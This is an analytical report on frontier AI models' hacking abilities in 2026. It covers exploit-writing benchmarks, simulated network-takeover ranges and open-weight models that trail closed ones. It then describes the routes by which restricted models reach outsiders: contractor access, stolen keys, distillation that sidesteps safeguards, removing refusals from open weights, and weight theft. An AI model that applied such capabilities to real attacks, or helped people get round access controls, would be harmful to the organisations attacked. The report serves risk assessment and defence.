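The February estimate rests on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a similar 4.2 months for programming tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI cannot tell by how much, because its short tasks are too easy for the strongest models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a low limit compared with its other tests.

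### Writing exploits for real flaws

ExploitBench, developed by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, is much harder. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. A program then checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution, where the attacker can run any instructions they like. To get that far, the model has to break out of V8's sandbox, a barrier that stops a mistake in handling one page's data from spreading further into the browser.

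The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, built its own version of the test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible goals, GPT-5.5 achieved 40.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved 38.1%. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, achieved 21.4%.

These averages understate the differences between the models, because the early steps are easy and the last ones matter most to an attacker. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on the original version. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. It reached full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to The Decoder.

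There are now at least three sets of ExploitBench scores, and news reports sometimes mix them up.

| Version | Unit | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with prompts to keep going or finish up | Average out of 16 | Mythos Preview 9.90, GPT-5.5 5.51 |
| CAISI, 8 July 2026 | Percentage of goals | Mythos Preview 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, Opus 4.8 38.1, GLM-5.2 21.4 |
| Joint UK and US test, 23 July 2026 | Percentage of goals | Leading US models 76.2, Kimi K3 32.2, GLM-5.2 24.4 |

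Differences between models are meaningful only within a row, because scores vary between tests. GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint test than it had two weeks earlier, and Mythos Preview scored 1.8 times as much as GPT-5.5 on the original version but only 1.4 times as much on CAISI's. Similarly, according to the research group Epoch AI, some early comparisons misleadingly found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both had nearly reached the maximum score on the tests then available, and some people were judging an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

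An assessment published by Bugcrowd compares Mythos Preview on this test to a well-trained specialist in writing exploits, above most security researchers but below the very best, especially those who know V8 deeply. At least one case is evidence that the model was not just repeating exploits from its training data, although all the flaws were public. For a 2023 flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. He knew of no public description of it.

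*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software, with 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model received a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had one attempt per flaw of up to two hours. Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits, GPT-5.5 produced 120 and GPT-5.4 produced 54. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only in February, produced 15. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each, or about $260 per working exploit once failures are included.

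In these runs, the researchers had turned off standard protections that most modern software uses, such as shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory. They then repeated the successful attempts with the protections on. Mythos Preview's exploits fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, a combined drop of roughly three-quarters for the two best models. The protections stopped nearly all of the five weaker models' exploits, leaving only three, all from GPT-5.4. Forty-five is still a lot of working exploits for a single attempt at each flaw, since Ablon and Bogart's specialists took weeks to write each of theirs.

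Other features of the test made the scores too low. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits throughout. They also counted an exploit only if it used the flaw they had supplied. Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw in another 69 cases, and GPT-5.5 in another 90. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it rejected the supplied flaw as useless and searched for another.

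The comparison between the two leading models is slightly uneven, because Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview attempts and gave the model an extra file of instructions. Both models exploited 91 of the flaws, Mythos Preview alone exploited another 56, and GPT-5.5 alone exploited another 26. A company that uses one model to decide which of its flaws are dangerous could therefore leave unfixed some that an attacker could exploit with the other.

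Most of Mythos Preview's successes in a test on the Firefox browser relied on the same two bugs, as critics of Anthropic's first announcement pointed out. The criticism was fair, because a model could get a very high score that way without being good at exploiting flaws in general. The newer tests count each flaw once. Mythos Preview produced complete exploits for 21 different flaws on ExploitBench and 157 on *ExploitGym*.

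Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Each model had to find the flaws in 12 contracts and take the money in a simulation. The contracts had all been exploited in real life, but the exploits became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about them. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12. It took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Contracts are much smaller than a browser, so their flaws are easier to find, but they are attractive targets for criminals because a successful exploit yields money directly, without a ransom negotiation.

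### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Soon after the April announcement, the security company Aisle showed small open-weight models the code that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, and the models identified it too. Many readers concluded that Mythos Preview's discoveries were unremarkable and that attackers already had all the ability they needed.

The experiment showed that small models can recognise a serious flaw, but finding one in a whole program is harder. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions (short blocks of code) contains a flaw, and a small model detects it 90% of the time but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless functions. If the model checks every function, it will probably report the real flaw, along with about 200 false alarms. Someone who tests it only on the faulty function will probably see it succeed, but won't see the false alarms.

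In a real search, someone has to check those 200 reports. A Mythos-class model can do this itself by running the program and trying to exploit each suspected flaw, discarding most of the false alarms before a person sees them. Some flaws also arise only from how distant parts of a program interact. In those cases, whoever selects the relevant passages for the model has already done much of the work of finding the flaw.

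Researchers have started to test these abilities separately. *AgentXploit* (2026) contains 72 real flaws in 12 projects built around AI agents. In one mode, the model gets a description of the flaw and has to exploit it. In another, it gets only the code and has to find the flaw as well. The difference between the two scores shows how much of a model's difficulty lies in the search. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tests models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview and gives them all the same tools. The paper calls Aisle's essay a useful technical check that credits both the strengths and the unevenness of current models.

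*HoF-Bench* showed that small models are still useful for finding possible flaws. Anyone can run a cheap model over an entire program and have a better one check what it flags. The larger gap this spring was in exploitation. Bugcrowd reports that the Chinese models GLM and Kimi could make V8 crash but could not turn the crashes into anything more powerful. Aisle's result therefore weakens the claim that only restricted models can find serious flaws, but it provides little evidence about whether small models can exploit them.

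### Attacks on simulated company networks

An attacker who has a working exploit must still get from the first compromised machine to something valuable. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test whether models can do this. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed AISI's other range at the time, a simulated industrial site.

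AISI has since built harder ranges. One, Doing Life, has ordinary protections such as real-time antivirus software. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models found unintended ways in.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
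| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
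| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Most of these figures come from ten runs each, so small differences mean little. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The results on Zero Energy are clearer because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, a streak with less than a 2% chance if its true success rate were below 70%. No model could complete even the weakly defended range before April, so this is a very large change in eight months.

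The usual objection to these results is that nobody was defending the networks. AISI makes the same point about The Last Ones, where models also weren't penalized for setting off alarms. In April it said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. In Zero Energy, better security controls did not stop the newest models, which answers part of the objection. But Zero Energy had no security team either, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra an early advantage. A team that noticed the intrusion could disconnect machines, change passwords and make the attacker start again.

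How much the lack of defenders on a test range matters depends on the victim. The intruders at Equifax went unnoticed for 76 days, and many smaller firms have nobody watching their networks at night. For victims like these, a range without defenders is fairly realistic. No result so far shows that a model can take over the network of a bank with a round-the-clock security team while that team is responding. But if the whole attack takes about five hours, even a good team would have to react quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

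The Last Ones also begins after the attacker has got into the network, so its results don't measure how often a model could get in by stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in an internet-connected machine.

### People working with models

All these tests measure a model working alone, not uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. A proper trial would give similar people the same hacking tasks, randomly assign half of them to use the model, and compare how many tasks each half completed and how long they took. It would need to include both novices and experts, since the model may help them differently.

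Results for models working alone still suggest what novices could do with them. If a model can take over a network without human help, a novice who can access and start it gains nearly all of its ability, so the novice's lack of skill matters much less than it used to. Lack of skill matters more with a model that succeeds one time in ten, because somebody has to understand why the other attempts failed.

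Wang and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could complete an exploit that a model left half-finished. Such an attempt scores zero, so the scores probably understate what a state agency's specialists could do with the same model. But experts also have more to check and correct, and plausible mistakes from the model can waste their time. Without a trial, it is hard to say whether AI narrows the gap between criminals and states or just makes both more productive.

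### How far open-weight models trail

A criminal who can't get a restricted model may be able to download one that is nearly as good. To estimate how far behind these open-weight models are, AISI takes a new one, finds the closed model with the most similar score, and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025.

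The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, including eight at expert level. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, came out five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and matched it. Using different tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

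The gap was larger on ranges. GLM-5.2 got only as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the seven-month-old Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The scores also don't show whether a model got stuck because it couldn't perform a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

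Open-weight models were also much cheaper. The table uses the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Full-length range run | Compared on short tasks with | Cost per task, open-weight against closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About $85 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | Opus 4.6 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Opus 4.5 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

The per-task costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time. At DeepSeek's prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts on a network for the cost of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if some succeed, but criminals who attack many firms can tolerate a high failure rate.

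A gap of only months can also mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but Mythos Preview, which arrived in the meantime, was far better than either. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

That month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the leading US models. It did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the US models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, but it completed the whole attack once. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security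 Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025, but it solved none of the tasks that required original research on real targets.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, may explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Because Fable's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, its outputs would contain plenty of good programming but few exploits. If this is right, safeguards that hinder criminals also make it harder for other developers to copy a model's hacking abilities.

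Developers can also train hacking skills directly, as Z.ai did by having its next model, GLM-5.3, practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench. Z.ai delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

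The newest measurement, published on 8 December 2026, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on the newer ranges and concludes that the gap has broadly held. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Mythos 5, and completed a harder version once. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

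These comparisons understate how useful open-weight models are to an attacker. The closed models were tested with their outer safeguards off, but a criminal with an ordinary account has to deal with them. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on and used their standard instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not have to trick or modify it. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that did not mention a bad purpose. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals altogether. Running the largest ones takes data-centre hardware (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), but criminals can rent it.

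The first head start lasted roughly seven months. Glasswing's launch partners had Mythos Preview by April, and the weights of an open model that performs like Mythos Preview's successor appeared in November. That was near the early end of Anthropic's forecast of when such models would become widely available. In the earlier worked example, a seven-month head start left attackers a 15% chance of winning the race for a given flaw.

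Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be weaker than Mythos 5 at writing difficult exploits. Kimi K3 was furthest behind on that skill, and the ranges test it less directly. Kimi K3.1 Pro also failed to complete Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra could already do when it was released in September. Attackers who want that level of ability still have to get it from a closed model.

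## How restricted hacking tools and AI models have reached outsiders

Developers of closed models have to keep them away from these attackers. Intelligence agencies and security firms had the same problem with hacking tools long before AI, and some of those tools ended up with criminals and rival states. The harm depended largely on whether anyone could make the stolen copies useless.

### EternalBlue

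EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It let an intruder take over a computer without a password and without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, and that it had brought in a great deal of intelligence.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017 for the flaw exploited by one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue for anyone to download.

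WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, according to the National Audit Office, which estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss run from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. A British researcher noticed that the program checked for an unregistered web address before it spread. He registered the address, which halted most of the outbreak on the day it began. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

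NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to get their data back. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House estimated total damage at more than $10 billion.

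Most of the victims could have installed the patch before either attack. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the computers WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released a fix in March, two months earlier. Users of Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, got a free patch only after the outbreak began. NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched machine could expose patched ones on the same network. The warning to Microsoft still did a lot of good, because without it every Windows computer with file sharing switched on would have been open to attack in April.

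Outsiders probably had some of the NSA's tools even before the Shadow Brokers appeared. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had used variants of other tools from the same collection since March 2016. Symantec thought the group had most likely rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack. An agency that uses an exploit against a capable opponent risks letting the opponent copy it. The NSA now uses Mythos models too, so it could again hold exploits that would hurt other people if it lost control of them.

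### Cobalt Strike

Security firms that have permission to attack a client's network often use a program called Cobalt Strike, first sold in 2012. It lets them control the computers they have broken into and move on to others. The vendor, now called Fortra, screens its customers. Criminals obtained copies anyway, removed the licence checks and shared the altered versions. Cobalt Strike became a standard tool for ransomware groups.

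In 2022, Google's analysts found illegal copies of 34 versions of Cobalt Strike, a hacking tool sold to security testers. The copies were usually at least one version behind the one on sale. In April 2023, Microsoft, Fortra, which sells the tool, and an association of health-care companies won a US court order against the servers that criminals used to run it. Microsoft had linked illegal copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health-care organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024, police forces working through Europol reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies, which took 593 of them offline. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of illegal copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

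Fortra and the police made the copies harder to use, but only about ten years after the program went on sale, and could not delete them. Fortra had this problem because each customer needed a copy of the program. An AI developer can instead keep its model on its own servers and let customers send it requests, so the developer can watch what they do and cut them off.

### Mythos Preview on its first day

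A handful of outsiders were using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord, and VKTR describes the channel as devoted to finding and getting into unreleased AI models.

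One member of the group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some legitimate access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group then guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. It still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

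According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had "no evidence" that the incident had affected its own systems. That wording suggests that the company learned of the intruders from someone else, although one of the main reasons for keeping a model on its own servers is to be able to monitor users. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* treats the incident as a warning about relying on suppliers to enforce a restriction.

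David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, and the group relied on a member who was a contractor. But a foreign intelligence service could also recruit a contractor, and would have much more reason than hobbyists to keep quiet about it.

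The New York Times reported in May that a member of a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos during a conference in Singapore in April, and that the company had refused. US officials told the newspaper it was all but certain that the Chinese government had approved the request. China's embassy in Washington said it did not know of the request and denied that the government was involved. The refusal did not close unofficial routes to the model. Anthropic's customers include many companies with staff and suppliers abroad, and it has since let far more organisations use its Mythos models.

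### Stolen keys

Programs usually reach an AI model with an API key, a long password tied to a customer's account, which is billed for each request. Anyone who has the key can use the model as that customer. Many customers accidentally leave keys in public code, phone apps or websites, which criminals search with automated tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a trade in which thieves sell keys to brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access to Claude. The resellers switch to a new key when an old one runs out.

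Some buyers of resold access are also victims. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, which Anthropic calls GTG-50021, claimed to sell discounted Claude access but passed customers' requests to a different model. The software it had customers install also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Criminals can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power that someone else pays for. Their requests appear under the owner's name, which helps hide them. Resellers also make identity checks less useful. One account that Anthropic investigated was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so knowing who had opened it would have revealed little about who was using it.

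The most ambitious attempt Anthropic has described came from GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. In one of those break-ins, the attacker took about 26 gigabytes of data and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The attacker then tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its stored passwords, including keys for several developers' models. After that, the attacker used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using stolen keys to run the attacks.

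The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. A likely reason is that a customer's key works only for the models that customer may use, so stealing many ordinary keys would not give a criminal access to a restricted model. The Discord group, by contrast, started with a contractor who already had some access. These cases suggest that limiting which people and suppliers can reach a model matters more than protecting ordinary customers' keys, although two cases are far too few to establish this.

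Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the period its report covers. That is good news for the first months of restricted access, but the company can report only the misuse it notices. It can cancel a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but finding out may take time. Criminals used one key for about three weeks, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys. A thief who loses one key can also buy another.

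### Copies made by distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, does not require breaking in. It is a normal technique, and *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses it too. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission and hide it.

Anthropic first accused Chinese developers of distilling its models in February 2026, when it attributed 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Fortune, 2026). In a letter of 10 June seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign and argued that distillation would help China match Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. Anthropic's September report gives higher figures, but they cover periods of very different lengths, so the totals are a poor guide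 to which company copied fastest.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | Between May and July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | Between May and July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

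According to Anthropic, these companies reached Claude through the same kind of resellers that buy stolen keys. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them as training data. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used transcripts bought from resellers, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. It also says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of those customers was probably connected to the Chinese military, so people Anthropic bars from its models may have used Claude without knowing it.

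The US government has made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the one about Fable and Kimi K3 on 22 July (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models and that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

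Moonshot denies copying Kimi K3 from existing models. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that the improvement came mainly from the company's own design work, including a training method that he said halves the computing needed for a given performance. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), which reports his remarks, adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of Kimi K3, also accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. After the September accusations, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a question sent outside office hours. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. These companies and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the agencies' accusations,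 according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, the state newspaper Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use themselves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, noted in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry's earlier reply about Moonshot had likewise combined a flat denial that Chinese companies had distilled US models with an argument that everyone distills.

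Outside researchers complained in July that nobody had published evidence against Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report gave many more details, but they come from a competitor's own records. The timing also raises doubts about the claim that Moonshot copied Fable 5, which was on sale for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If Moonshot did copy it, it probably did so late in Kimi K3's training. Large-scale copying of Claude seems likely on the published evidence, but it is much less clear how much of the Chinese models' ability this copying explains.

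Zhipu's case is the most useful one for hacking. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of flaws into hacking challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled so many of the answers. They switched to another US company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's work, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards. This supports The Decoder's explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit scores. It also means that one developer's strict safeguards achieve less if a competitor's are loose.

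However, blocking hacking requests may not be enough. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's answers (a "distilled" model) could gain dangerous hacking skills even when few of those answers concerned hacking, because it also learned the stronger model's general reasoning. The distilled model does not inherit the stronger model's safeguards. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and a developer that relied only on copying would always be behind. But an attacker does not need the newest model to exploit organisations that patch slowly. If a distilled model's developer publishes its weights, nobody can withdraw it.

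### Theft of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals them and rents enough hardware can run the full model in private, remove its refusals and keep it for good.

The usual standard for protecting weights is a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It identifies 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

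| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Resources RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional working alone | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

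In 2024, RAND thought that no developer could yet reach level 5 on its security scale and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. These protections are close to RAND's level 3. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended only level 2 for a model that gives substantial help with serious cyberattacks, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists measures such as restricted access and outside audits but doesn't place them on RAND's scale. None of the three companies claimed in these documents that it could keep out a determined state.

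A model's size gives some protection against theft because larger files take longer to copy. Industry estimates reported by the Financial Times put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would total eight terabytes and take more than seven days to send at 100 megabits per second. Anthropic's 2025 measures include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, to give security staff time to notice a theft. These limits are less useful against an insider who can change them.

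Developers have lost control of model weights soon after sharing them with others. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither model was nearly as capable at hacking as Mythos.

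No theft of a leading developer's restricted weights has become public, but that is weak evidence that none has happened, because successful thefts can stay secret. EternalBlue became known because the Shadow Brokers sought publicity, and the Discord group because someone talked to a journalist. An intelligence service that had stolen Mythos would use it sparingly and tell nobody. Buckeye's use of NSA tools became public three years after it began. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023, and outsiders learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. US prosecutors say a Google engineer indicted in 2024 had copied secret files on the company's AI chips and data centres for about a year before Google found out.

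Case histories also leave out most of the tools that never leaked. The private group in Ablon and Bogart's study, for example, typically kept its exploits secret for years. A few famous leaks are not enough to estimate the chance that a particular model will be stolen, because nobody can count the secret thefts or the tools that never leaked.

### What the outsider keeps

| Route | What the outsider gets | Can the owner take it back? |
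|---|---|---|
| Misusing an approved user's access | The restricted model, for a limited time and on servers where its developer could watch | Yes, once it notices |
| Stolen or resold keys | Whatever the key's owner can use, usually with safeguards | Yes, but the thief can buy another key |
| Distillation | A copy, probably weaker, without the original's safeguards | No |
| Theft of the weights | The full model, permanently and in private | No |
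| Copying an ordinary hacking program | The program, usually an old version | No, but police can shut down servers that run it |
| Stealing an exploit | One way into unpatched systems | No, but patching makes it useless |

An intruder can keep using exploits written with a model against unpatched systems long after losing access to it. The Discord group reportedly had two weeks of unnoticed access. Mythos Preview wrote exploits so quickly in the *ExploitGym* tests that this would be enough time for a criminal with some money to collect a stock of them.

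Stolen model weights would be harder to deal with than EternalBlue was. Once Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, the exploit worked only against unpatched computers, but a stolen Mythos-class model could keep finding new flaws. The best hope would be that defenders with newer models had already found and fixed most of the flaws it could find.

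## Reported use of AI by criminal groups

Criminals were using AI to break into organisations before Mythos Preview existed, and most of the cases documented since then involve ordinary commercial models. These cases are evidence of what AI adds in real attacks, where some victims have working defences and the attacker usually wants money. The strength of that evidence depends on how investigators learned of the cases.

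### How investigators find out

Anthropic based its September report on records of what customers asked its models to do, so it could follow some attacks from the search for victims to the sorting of stolen files. It could not see what the same criminals asked other companies' models to do, or how they used models they had downloaded. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases for the report, and says they are not typical of misuse.

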